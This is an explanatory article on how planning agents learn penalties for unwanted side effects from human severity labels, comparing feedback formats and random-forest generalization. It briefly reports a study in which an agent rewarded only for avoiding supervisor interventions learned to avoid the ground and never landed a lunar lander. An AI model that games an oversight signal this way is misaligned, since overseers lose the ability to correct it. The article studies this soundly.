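# Severity labels for agents that plan without knowing their side effects

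## Agents that plan without knowing their side effects

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to reach a goal. Many agents plan by using a model of their surroundings to work out which actions reach the goal best. A side effect, called a "negative side effect" in research papers, is an unwanted effect of the agent's actions that its model leaves out. For example, a robot that pushes a box across a room by the shortest path may complete its task but dirty a rug along the way, because nothing in its model marks the rug as something to protect.

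People can help an agent reduce such damage by labelling particular actions in particular situations as causing no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. The agent turns these severity labels into penalties and plans again. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein began this line of work in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), where an agent learns a penalty from human feedback after deployment. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), by the same three researchers, gives the fullest account of the theory. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), Anand and colleagues tested the newest version on a physical robot arm with 30 participants.

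### The box and the rug

The planning model in all this work is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices whose results may be uncertain. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a box-pushing world, a 15-by-15 grid, that illustrates the parts of such a process.

A state is everything the model records about the situation at one moment. In the box-pushing world, a state has four entries, ⟨x, y, b, c⟩, where x and y are the robot's location, b is whether it is pushing the box, and c is the current cell's surface type. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving to the next cell. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In one version of the domain, an action works as intended with probability 0.9, and the robot slides to the right with probability 0.1. The model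 is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

The last part is a cost for each action in each state. (The papers define rewards, and a cost is a reward with the sign turned round.) Every action in the box-pushing world costs 1, a unit of time. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and its expected total cost from a state s is

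V(s) = C(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The discount factor γ, 0.95 in these experiments, makes later costs count slightly less. Planning means finding the policy with the lowest expected cost. With a cost of 1 per action and nothing else to pay for, that policy is simply the quickest way to get the box to the goal. This is the robot's primary objective.

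The floor has several types of surface. Pushing the box over surface type 1 causes a severe side effect, pushing it over type 2 causes a mild one, and everything else is harmless, including driving over a rug without the box. In the basic version of the domain, the robot can tell the surfaces apart but has no costs attached to them, so a push over the rug has a cost of 1, the same as a push over bare floor.

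### What counts as a side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues define side effects in terms of trajectories. A trajectory ζ is a sequence of state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ) recording what the agent did in each state. A function N(ζ, E), which the agent does not know, gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows ζ in environment E. E is the real environment, not the agent's model of it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) similarly defines side effects as changes in the real world, which an inaccurate model may fail to predict. Its definition also covers harmless and welcome changes, whereas the work on severity labels deals only with unwanted ones.

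In the simplest case, the trajectory is a single state-action pair. A side effect is immediate (the papers' term is "Markovian") if the harm follows at once from one action in one state. Dirtying the rug is immediate because whether a push does damage depends on the cell and the box, not on the robot's earlier path. Other harm depends on the whole trajectory. For example, a floor might withstand two crossings with a heavy box and scuff on the third. No single crossing causes the scuff by itself, so a label on any one of them would mislead the agent.

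How bad a side effect is and whether it occurs are separate questions. The penalty in the 2022 definition depends on the trajectory, the environment and a parameter for the user's tolerance. Two households can own the same rug and feel differently about dirt on it, so a designer cannot look up the right penalty in advance, even for a side effect that everybody foresees.

A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it. Otherwise it is unavoidable, as when a delivery dirties a rug that covers the entire floor. The definition does not limit how much longer the policy that avoids the side effect may take. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that a user might prefer some dirt on the rug to a delivery that takes ten times as long.

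Suppose the robot can choose among three routes to the goal, that its moves always succeed, and that costs add up without discounting.

| Route | Task cost | Cells where pushing the box does damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | one severe |
| B | 12 | three mild |
| C | 18 | none |

The side effects here are avoidable because route C exists. An agent that knows only the task cost takes route A. Counting damaged cells does not show whether B would be an improvement, since A damages fewer cells but the damage on B is milder.

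### Why a good model still misses them

Anand and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot's model contains everything it needs to complete its task and lacks only details unrelated to that task. The state of the rug is such a detail. It changes neither the length of the path nor the chance that a push succeeds, so the robot will pass a designer's test of whether the box arrives on time, whatever happens to the rug.

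The designer could probably have thought of this rug, but knowledge of side effects is often missing. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, gives three reasons. Harmful effects are hard to list before they happen. Designers also deploy systems in settings different from the ones they built and tested them in. And many side effects violate somebody's preferences, which vary between people and cultures and are hard to write down.

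The survey's cases come from ordinary products. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem discovered only after the machines had reached Asia. An autonomous car that minimizes travel time drives fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians. In each case the machine was doing its task, perhaps even optimally given the information it had.

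Better sensors would not be enough to fix this. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out in the survey that an agent may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. A side effect also doesn't prove that the objective is bad. Autonomous cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. The cars' instruction not to run into obstacles matched what people wanted, but the cars didn't know that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving. The developers later added that knowledge.

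### Collect feedback, learn a penalty, replan

If the designer cannot supply the missing knowledge, someone who watches the agent work may be able to. Saisubramanian and colleagues turn this idea into a three-step method.

The agent first collects data about side effects. Usually a person supplies it, for example by approving or correcting the agent's actions. Where human feedback is too expensive, the agent can explore in a simulator that returns penalties. A designer then has to specify those penalties, which brings back part of the original difficulty.

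In the second step, the agent trains a predictor on this data. The trained predictor is the learned penalty function, which estimates the penalty for every state-action pair, including the many that nobody has marked. In the experiments, the penalties are 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. If a person objects to the box on one cell of the rug, the predictor should ideally also penalize pushing the box over the other cells, but not crossing them without it.

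The agent then computes a new policy using both the task cost and the learned penalty. The 2022 version puts the task first, and a limit called the slack sets how much extra task cost the robot may incur to reduce the penalty. Anand and colleagues instead add the two quantities with fixed weights. They also repeat the first two steps, using each round of answers to help choose the next questions, until the question budget runs out or the predictions match the answers closely enough.

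The states, actions and transition function stay the same throughout. The robot learns only that pushing a box in a certain kind of state carries a penalty of a certain size. It never learns what the box does to a rug, and it may not be able to perceive the dirt.

According to the survey, the reason to add a second function rather than correct the first is that a redesigned reward function can make the agent worse at its task or create new risks. Developers would have to test the whole system again and probably take it out of service in the meantime. A separate penalty leaves the tested description of the task unchanged. This is a good reason to keep the two functions separate, but adding a penalty also changes the agent's behavior. A robot that detours around the rug may cross things that no one has been asked to grade.

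### What the method assumes

The 2022 method covers side effects that meet four conditions, and each of them does real work.

The side effects must be undesirable but not catastrophic. A planner that puts the task first will accept some damage whenever the slack is too small to avoid it, which is tolerable only when the damage is minor, such as a dirty rug. The survey contrasts a car that splashes people with a car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals. Saisubramanian and colleagues expect developers to respond to the second kind of failure by suspending the system and redesigning the model. The 2022 article adds that the order of priorities may have to change when side effects are safety-critical.

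The side effects must also be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same side effect. One correct label is then enough for that state-action pair. If a robot occasionally slips while pushing a box, and scratches the wall in one slip out of five, a person who watched it for an afternoon might see no scratch and approve everything. This condition can be partly relaxed when one state in the model stands for several real situations of different severity, because the agent can use the expected penalty, weighting each situation by its likelihood.

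The third condition is that the side effects are immediate. It is probably the most restrictive one, because the method assigns a penalty to each state-action pair and the planner adds these penalties up along the route. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle harm that does not split into such a sum, like the floor that scuffs on the third crossing.

Finally, the side effects must not prevent the agent from completing its task. This condition excludes less than it seems to, because the harm that escapes notice is the kind that leaves the task intact. Harm that blocks the task is comparatively easy to identify, since the robot fails and somebody looks into it.

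Anand and colleagues also assume that any human feedback is immediate and accurate, and they limit their work to discrete environments, whose states can be listed one by one. The assumption about accuracy is more convenient than realistic. The 2022 article already names slow and mistaken human answers as a problem for future work.

### Deviation penalties and questions about features

Other researchers have tried to do without grades of harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the agent's reward a penalty for disturbing its environment. At each step the agent receives

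r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline might be the state in which the agent started, or the state that would have come about had it done nothing. Both choices can backfire. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it, because the eaten sushi would count as a deviation. With inaction as the baseline, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt has a reason to put the vase back afterwards, since without its help the vase would have broken. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step.

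Their measure d is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, so breaking a hundred vases counts for more than breaking one. But d measures lost options, not how much people mind a side effect. A stain on an heirloom and a stain on a doormat rule out about the same number of future states. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to label anything. Krakovna and colleagues argue that explicitly penalizing every disruption takes a great deal of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex and varied environments. The same objection applies to severity labels unless a few labels are enough to cover many side effects.

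In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), the agent asks the user which side effects are allowed. It has a complete model of its environment, so it knows that its quickest route will dirty a carpet, but it doesn't know whether that is allowed. It sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about, and treats the unsure ones as forbidden until the user says otherwise. To avoid burdening the user, it asks about only a few features, chosen to limit how much it could lose by not having asked a better question. For each one, the user answers that the agent may or may not change it.

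Depending on the user's answers, the robot may take any of the three routes. If the user forbids only the severe damage, it takes route B. It would do so even if all of B's cells were mild ones instead of three, because permitted damage carries no penalty. If the user forbids both kinds, it takes route C, however long C is. Without route C, that user's robot would have no permitted route. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the agent asks questions until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user that it cannot reach the goal safely. Stopping is right when no one could accept the damage, but if the damage is a dirty rug, the user may well want the box delivered anyway, by whichever route does the least harm. To find that route, the robot needs to know how bad each kind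 of damage is, which it cannot learn from the deviation penalty or the questions about features.

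## How human feedback becomes severity labels

People have to supply the missing grades of harm, and how much they can convey depends on how the agent asks. The same person, considering the same harm, answers a yes-or-no question about one move differently from a request to show a better move. The form of the answer is called the feedback format. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) set out most of the formats in use today. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared them at length in 2022, and *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* added ranking and two versions in which the person also states how severe the side effect is.

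### From an answer to a label

Anand and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that carries a block to a bin across a table with a cardboard box and a glass bowl on it. They count hitting the box as a mild side effect and hitting the bowl as a severe one.

In the most informative format, the agent picks state-action pairs at random, without repeats, and the person replies with the exact penalty for each, such as 5 for moving into the cardboard, which the agent records. This is also the least realistic format. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat it as an ideal case because people can hardly be expected to put exact numbers on randomly chosen moves.

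With approval feedback, the agent again picks a pair at random, but the person only accepts or rejects the action. In the 2026 study with a physical arm, participants watched a simulation of a single move and clicked "yes" or "no" to say whether it was safe. The agent records a yes as no side effect. A no is harder to interpret because people differ in which side effects they accept. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish strict approval, where the person rejects every action that has a side effect, from lenient approval, where the person rejects only actions with severe ones. They note that even yes-or-no answers can be hard to give, since a single move out of context doesn't show what the agent is trying to do.

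A rejection doesn't show how severe a side effect is, so the agent needs a rule for assigning severity. In all this work, an unacceptable action counts as severe unless the person states its severity. The 2020 and 2022 papers apply this rule by giving every rejected action a fixed penalty, which the 2022 experiments set to the largest penalty in the problem. Anand and colleagues apply the rule to the labels themselves. The rule is cautious because mistaking mild harm for severe harm leads to a needless detour, while the opposite mistake may break the bowl. But the agent never records a side effect as mild unless somebody says it is.

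In annotated approval, the person who rejects an action also marks its side effect as mild or severe. This gives the agent all three severity labels without asking anyone for a number.

With corrections, the person watches the robot carry out its own plan, stops it when it is about to do something unacceptable, and shows it an acceptable action instead. Participants in the arm study first saw the planned move in simulation. If they judged it unsafe, the real arm went to the place in question and they pushed it by hand in a safer direction. The agent labels the action the person showed harmless and assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable, and therefore severe. If nobody interrupts, it labels its own action harmless. When every available action does damage, the person shows the least harmful one, and the agent labels that harmless too. In annotated corrections, the person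 also says how severe the side effect of the robot's own action would have been.

In ranking, the person compares two actions in the same state and picks the safer one. The agent labels the chosen action harmless and the other severe. If both are equally safe or unsafe, the person may pick either, but the agent still labels one harmless and the other severe.

The last format uses demonstrations. In the 2022 version, the person performs the whole task from start to goal. In the 2026 version, the person demonstrates one safe action in each state the agent asks about. The agent compares each demonstrated action with the one its own policy prescribes, rather than imitating the person. It labels its own action as harmless if the two match and severe if they don't. The papers call this demo-action mismatch.

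A mismatch between an agent's action and a human demonstrator's is weak evidence of harm, because two different actions can both be acceptable in the same state. An agent that treats every mismatch as an error will therefore mark many safe states as dangerous. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about agents that learn in a simulator and then make serious errors in the real world because they cannot tell certain situations apart. In one of its feedback formats, the agent reviews the mismatches after the demonstration and asks whether its own action would have been acceptable. The later formats for severity labels omit this review, though it would add only one question per mismatch.

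The 30 participants in the arm study used four of the formats above: approval, corrections, ranking and demonstrations. None of these lets a person say how severe a side effect is, so under the default rule none of their answers could produce the label "mild", although the task included mild side effects.

### One state, four actions

Suppose the arm can move in four directions. Left and back lead over empty tabletop, forward leads into the cardboard box, and right leads into the glass bowl. The agent plans to move forward because that is the shortest way to the bin. When asked for a better move, the person shows left. Suppose also that the agent asks about all four actions when the feedback is exact penalties or any kind of approval, and asks the person to compare forward with right when the feedback is a ranking. The table gives the label the agent records for each action.

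| Format | Left (empty table) | Forward (cardboard box) | Right (glass bowl) | Back (empty table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | none | mild | severe | none |
| Exact penalty | none | mild | severe | none |
| Annotated approval | none | mild | severe | none |
| Strict approval | none | severe | severe | none |
| Lenient approval | none | none | severe | none |
| Correction | none | severe | severe | severe |
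| Annotated correction | none | mild | severe | severe |
| Ranking | no label | none | severe | no label |
| Demonstration | no label | severe | no label | no label |

Lenient approval leaves the mild side effect unrecorded, so an agent that learned from it would push through any number of cardboard boxes. Strict approval gives mild and severe side effects the same label. With a correction, the person could show only one of the two harmless moves, and the agent wrongly labeled the other as harmful. Annotated correction fixes the label for the cardboard box but not for that harmless move, because the person grades only the action that the robot was about to take. Ranking labels the cardboard box harmless just because the bowl would have been worse. If the agent had asked about left and back instead, it would have recorded a severe side effect for one of them, even though both moves pass over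 an empty table.

How much these mistakes matter depends on what else the robot can do. As long as it can go left, strict approval's mistake does no harm, because the robot should avoid both the box and the bowl anyway. If something blocks the way left and back, both remaining moves are labeled "severe" and the agent has no reason to prefer hitting cardboard to hitting glass. Lenient approval leads to the right choice here, though for the wrong reason. A correction also leads to the right choice, since the person would show forward as the less harmful option. But the agent then records the collision with the box as harmless, so it has no reason to avoid that corner of the table the next time it plans a route.

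### The 2022 comparison

Saisubramanian and colleagues measured how much damage an agent still does after learning from each format. They used the box-pushing world and a driving simulation in which a car crosses a grid at low speed (a cost of 2 per move) or high speed (a cost of 1). Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, which is a mild side effect, or a severe one if a pedestrian is nearby. They tested five instances of each domain on 15-by-15 grids and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. A program answered up to 7,000 queries in place of a human. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than 19 hours to answer that many, so only the results for small query budgets have practical meaning.

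The comparison ranged from an agent that never asks anything to one that knows every side effect from the start. When the side effects were avoidable, corrections reduced the penalty with the fewest queries. Exact penalties and strict approval also reduced it greatly with 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because the agent never learned about mild damage. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but a larger budget did not always lower the penalty.

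Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons why demonstrations performed poorly. A good demonstration contains few examples of harmful actions and provides no information about states the demonstrator never enters. The demonstrator's route may also exceed what the agent's slack permits, so the agent cannot use it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had encountered the coverage problem four years earlier, when demonstrations sometimes missed important errors that the agent would later make.

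Corrections lead partly because of how feedback is counted. One correction labels every action in a state, while one approval labels a single state-action pair. The budget also excludes the time a person spends watching the robot when it is doing nothing wrong. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that such constant oversight may be infeasible in many settings.

They then repeated the comparison with unavoidable side effects. They used only the box-pushing world, because a car can always avoid the side effect by slowing down for a puddle. No amount of slack would have eliminated the damage, so they set the slack at 15 percent of the expected task cost. Most formats did about as well as before, but strict approval did worse, because an agent that must do some damage has to choose the milder kind, and it can't tell from strict approval which kind is milder.

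Suppose that, in the earlier example, route C is closed and route B, with a task cost of 12, crosses one mild cell instead of three. Route A has a task cost of 10 and crosses one severe cell. With the true labels, the penalties are 10 for A and 5 for B, and the robot takes B if the slack allows it. After strict approval, both routes have a penalty of 10. The planning algorithm breaks ties by choosing the lower task cost, so the robot takes A and does the worse damage to save two units of time.

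Demonstrations, however, caught up with the other formats when side effects were unavoidable. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation for strict approval, because demonstrations don't distinguish between severities either. The 2022 article doesn't explain the result, which may not generalize because it comes from only one domain and five instances.

An agent can explore in a simulator instead of asking people. At each step, it takes a random action with a fixed probability and otherwise follows its usual policy. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and found little difference. In all three cases, the agent spent most of its time near its usual route and covered far less of the state space than randomly chosen questions did. This did little harm, since the states near that route are often the ones that matter for the task.

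### Combining formats

If each format distorts the labels in its own way, a second format might correct the first. Anand and Saisubramanian tested this in three simulated domains in the December 2024 version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*. In the first, a robot crosses a city, where driving over grass is mildly harmful and driving over grass with puddles is severely harmful. In the second, it may break vases, which is mild on carpet and severe on a hard floor. Side effects are unavoidable in both domains. In the third, the robot pushes a box through hazard zones and can prevent all damage by wrapping the box first, at a cost of 1.

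The human was again a program. It chose among the safe actions A* in a state with probability

Pr(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, a′),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and the sum runs over all actions a′ in A*. This simulated person prefers good actions to mediocre ones but sometimes shows a mediocre one, and never shows an unsafe one.

Among the single formats, corrections again needed the least feedback in all three domains, and demonstrations were again less effective. Approval and annotated approval performed about equally, and both needed many samples. This is surprising after the 2022 result, because annotation supplies the information that strict approval lacks, and two of the three domains had unavoidable side effects. One possible explanation is that the agent needed more labelled pairs rather than more detail about each pair. Both formats label one action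 at a time, so annotation makes each label more precise without increasing the number of labelled actions.

Most of the pairs that worked well included corrections. Approval improved considerably when the agent combined it with plain or annotated corrections, and so did ranking, which was weak by itself. But the agent needed far more samples to learn the severities when it combined approval with annotated approval, probably because the two formats conflicted. The first labels a collision with a cardboard box as severe, the second labels the same collision as mild, and the agent has to learn from both.

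The order of the formats mattered too. In the box-pushing domain, demonstrations followed by corrections led to a lower penalty on a small budget, but in the vase domain, corrections followed by demonstrations worked better. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the right order is often impossible to know in advance, so they argue for letting the agent choose the format as it goes along. They also tried an implicit format, in which the agent treats an action as acceptable if its outcome lies where the person is looking, but only in an Atari game with recorded eye movements. The 2026 article leaves this format out.

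Research outside side effects has produced similar results. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six feedback formats in ten environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving, and trained an agent on the reward function learned from each. No format did best in every environment. Descriptions, in which one score covers a whole group of similar state-action pairs, generally did best, but demonstrations beat them in a swimming task. Descriptions would suit severity labels well, because people naturally say that hitting glass is severe and hitting cardboard is mild, whatever the direction of the move. None of the formats in the severity-label papers allows such descriptions.

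### When people step in, and why

Corrections did well in both comparisons, but there the simulated person stepped in exactly when the agent's action was unacceptable. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, objects to methods that treat every human intervention as "a uniform penalty" and so lose what the person was trying to teach. He proposes a model of the decision to intervene:

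P(intervene | s) = E_a[Φ(E_a′[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)] − c)].

Here, a is what the person would do, a′ is what the person expects the robot to do, and E is the average over each. Q is the value of an action, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. People step in when they expect their own action to be better than the robot's by more than the effort of intervening. Bıyık also counts it as evidence that the robot is doing acceptably when the person doesn't intervene.

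If people behave like this, corrections share some of the weakness of lenient approval. A supervisor who only slightly minds a dented cardboard box may not get up to correct the agent, which will then record the collision as harmless. This is more likely when the effort c is higher, so the same supervisor could produce different labels from across the room than from beside the robot.

Korkmaz and Bıyık, who introduced the model in *MILE* (2025), acknowledge a further limit. The model uses only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) have since found evidence that people do look further back. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks, yielding 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The robot's action was about as good, relative to the best available one, when people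 took over as when they did not. Takeovers differed in that the robot had stopped making progress, or had lost some, over the preceding steps.

This is a problem for an agent that labels one state-action pair per correction, because the action it was taking when the person stepped in may be no worse than the ones before it, yet still gets the label "severe". Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the participants' corrections were often poor. Where a person had taken over, the trained robot often preferred a different action with a higher value, such as grasping an object from the left rather than the right. A rule that rejects every action except the one shown would have rejected the better grasp. However, these participants were helping a robot finish its task. Someone who watches for a particular kind of damage, such as damage to a rug, has a visible event to react to and may time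 the intervention more exactly.

*Res-HIL* (2026) partly addresses the problem of uncertain timing. It spreads the penalty over several steps before an intervention, with the largest share on the last step and progressively smaller shares on earlier ones. It counts only the first few interventions in an episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward. The penalty varies with timing but not with severity, so the robot would receive the same penalty for hitting the cardboard box as for hitting the bowl.

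People also differ in what their interventions rule out. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyzes agents that receive a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. In one of its simulations, the supervisor stops a lunar lander only when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Agents that learn severity labels have some protection against this, because they keep their original objective alongside the penalty.

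If a supervisor steps in whenever the agent departs from the best policy, the agent can avoid interventions only by following that policy. If the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state, the agent can still do nearly anything else. An agent that treats every action except the one shown as bad assumes the first kind of supervisor, but a person who just wants the robot to avoid hitting the glass bowl is the second kind.

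## Extending labels from marked states to unmarked ones

In every feedback format, people's answers cover only some state-action pairs, but the agent needs a penalty for each pair before it can plan. In the 2022 driving simulation, a state combines one of 225 cells with a speed, whether there is a puddle, and whether there is a pedestrian. That allows up to 1,800 states, each with several possible actions. Saisubramanian and colleagues fill in the missing penalties with a random forest, a common machine-learning method, and the papers from 2024 to 2026 do the same.

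### How a random forest fills the gaps

A random forest consists of many decision trees. Suppose people have labelled some moves in the box-pushing world, and the agent describes each move by two features: whether the robot is pushing the box, and what type of surface it is on. To build a tree, the training algorithm picks the yes-or-no question about one feature that best separates the labels. The first question might be "Is the robot pushing the box?", because every move without the box is harmless. Among the pushing moves, the next question might be "Is this surface type 1?" The algorithm continues until each group contains only one label or is too small to split. The tree then predicts the label of an unlabelled move from the group that the move's answers lead to.

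A single tree can change a lot when a few examples change. The algorithm therefore trains each tree on a different random sample of the labelled examples and combines the trees' predictions. *Statistical Learning in Preclinical Drug Proarrhythmic Assessment* (2021), which sorts drugs by their risk of disturbing the heart's rhythm, uses 500 trees and takes a majority vote. A forest that predicts a number takes the average instead.

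Hyperparameters, such as the number of trees and their maximum depth, have to be set before training. The severity-label papers try randomly chosen settings and compare them by three-fold cross-validation. For each setting, the program splits the labelled examples into three parts, trains on two and measures the error on the third, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. It keeps the setting with the lowest mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and recorded values.

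### Predicting a penalty or a category

The 2022 forest is a regression model that predicts the penalty directly. The later forests are classifiers that predict a label (none, mild or severe), and the agent then looks up the penalty for that label.

The regression and classification versions agree as long as similar moves have the same label. They can diverge when labels conflict, for example when one format records a collision as mild and another records it as severe. Suppose ten labelled moves look identical to the agent, and six are labelled "none" and four "severe". With penalties of 0 and 10, regression predicts about 4. The classifier predicts the majority label, "none", so the agent receives no penalty for a move that people marked as severe four times out of ten.

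Regression is the more cautious choice, and it fits the 2022 article's advice to use the expected penalty when one state stands for several real situations. But it also blurs distinctions, since five harmless labels and five severe ones average to 5, the same as a move that everybody agrees is mild. A classifier could avoid both problems if the agent kept each label's share of the votes and weighted the penalties by those shares, but the papers use only the winning label.

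Classification allows the penalties to change without retraining. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, used penalties of 1, 5 and 10, and changed the 1 to 0 later that year. With regression, they would have had to convert the data and train the forest again.

### One label for every cell of the same kind

Much of the generalization comes from the designer's choice of features. The box-pushing forest receives b (whether the robot is pushing the box) and c (the surface type), but not the coordinates x and y. One label for pushing the box over a rug therefore applies to every cell of that rug and of any other rug of the same type. The other domains in the table below also leave out the coordinates.

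| Domain | Features used for training | Distinct combinations | Harmful combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing (2022) | pushing the box, surface type | 6 | 1 mild, 1 severe |
| Driving (2022) | speed, puddle, pedestrian | up to 8 | 1 mild, 1 severe |
| Navigation | surface, puddle | 3 | 1 mild, 1 severe |
| Vase | vase, carpet | 3 | 1 mild, 1 severe |
| Push | box, wrapped, hazard zone | 4 | 1 |

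The counts for the last three domains come from the December 2024 version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, whose method needs them to set the number of groups of states. The four combinations listed for the push domain omit a wrapped box in a hazard zone, even though the robot is supposed to avoid the damage by wrapping the box. Adding that combination and an unwrapped box on safe ground would make six.

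In the navigation domain, the three combinations are concrete, grass, and grass with a puddle, which correspond exactly to the labels none, mild and severe. Three correct labels would cover the whole city, and a three-row table would work as well as a random forest. Such domains can show whether an agent asks useful questions and plans well with the answers, but they hardly test whether it can extend labels to unfamiliar situations.

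Cross-validation doesn't test this either. With so few combinations, nearly every example in the test part has an exact double in the training parts, so a low error means that the labels are consistent with one another. A harder test would leave a combination out of the driving agent's training, such as high speed, a puddle and a pedestrian together, and then ask for a prediction about it. The published experiments don't include one.

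A forest's prediction for a combination it has no examples of can depend on details unrelated to harm, such as how surface types are numbered. In the box-pushing world, surface type 1 is severe, 2 is mild and 3 is harmless. If the surface type enters as a number, a tree trained only on types 2 and 3 will split between them and treat type 1 like type 2. This guess is reasonable only because the numbering happens to follow severity. If the harmless surface had been number 2 and the mild one number 3, the same tree would predict that the severe surface was harmless.

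The robot-arm task in the 2026 version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* is more demanding because severity depends on both the cargo and the obstacle. If the arm is carrying a plush toy, hitting a fragile object is mild and hitting a sturdy one is harmless. If it is carrying a rigid white box, hitting a fragile object is severe and hitting a sturdy one is mild. Labels for the toy alone would give the wrong severity for the box in both cases, so the agent has to see examples of each cargo. It still has only six combinations of cargo and obstacle to learn, including those with no obstacle.

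Choosing the features also takes knowledge that the designer supposedly lacks. A designer who keeps the surface type and drops the coordinates has to suspect that damage depends on what the floor is made of and not on where it is. The designer doesn't need to know which surfaces are delicate or how delicate they are, but does need a good guess about what kind of feature matters. That guess can be wrong. If a house has an heirloom rug in one room and an old rug of the same material in another, location is what separates severe damage from mild. A designer who is unsure could keep the coordinates and use the forest to learn which features predict harm, but this would take many more labels. If the agent can't perceive the relevant feature, no choice among the remaining ones will make up for it.

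### Equal steps between labels

The 2026 version codes none, mild and severe as 0, 1 and 2, and selects the classifier's settings by mean squared error. If the error is computed from these codes, predicting "none" for a severe side effect adds (2 − 0)² = 4 to the total squared error, while confusing two neighbouring labels adds 1. The forest treats the labels as unordered categories, so their order affects only which settings are selected.

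Mean squared error on these codes treats mild as halfway between none and severe. This makes no difference in the experiments, because the penalties 0, 5 and 10 are equally spaced too. But suppose a user hardly minds mild damage and the penalties are 0, 1 and 10. One classifier mistakes four mild side effects for harmless, and another mistakes a single severe one for harmless. Both have a total squared error of 4 on the codes, but on the penalties the first has a total of 4 and the second has 100.

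*Classification of Ordinal Data* recommends errors that grow with the distance between class numbers "in the absence of better information". An agent with severity labels has better information, since it knows the penalties it will plan with, and it could measure the error on those. Choosing distances is a problem for ordinal classification in general, however. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (Amigó and Mizzaro, 2020) says that the most popular measures for ordered categories either ignore the order or assume distances that nobody has established. It proposes a measure based on information theory that does neither.

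Other methods use the order during training. An ordered random forest, which *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction* (2026) applies to monsters in tabletop role-playing games, replaces one classifier for K ordered levels with K − 1 yes-or-no forests. For three severity labels, the first forest would estimate F₁, the probability that a move is harmless, and the second F₂, the probability that it is at most mild. The probabilities of the labels follow by subtraction:

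P(none) = F₁, P(mild) = F₂ − F₁, P(severe) = 1 − F₂.

If F₁ is 0.3 and F₂ is 0.8, the move is harmless with probability 0.3, mild with probability 0.5 and severe with probability 0.2. The calculation doesn't use distances between the labels. Because the two forests train separately, F₁ can exceed F₂ when a category has few examples, as is often the case with side effects. This would give "mild" a negative probability, so the method sets that probability to zero and rescales the others.

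A different method, the ordinal forest, learns the spacing between categories from the data, so the steps can differ in size. *Ordinal Mixed-Effects Random Forest* (2024) explains that the method assumes a continuous quantity underlies the ordered categories and replaces the category numbers with scores chosen to give the best predictions. These scores would still be a poor source of penalties, because they reflect what makes the labels easy to predict, not how much people mind the damage.

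### Which states people label

Feedback formats also differ in which states they label. Randomly chosen questions can cover the whole state space, while corrections and demonstrations cover only the states along a route. Saisubramanian and colleagues found in 2020 that these differences bias which side effects an agent discovers.

Their 2022 article maps how often each format sampled each part of the driving simulation's state space over 7,000 queries. Formats based on random sampling covered the most space, and Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute those formats' better performance to this coverage.

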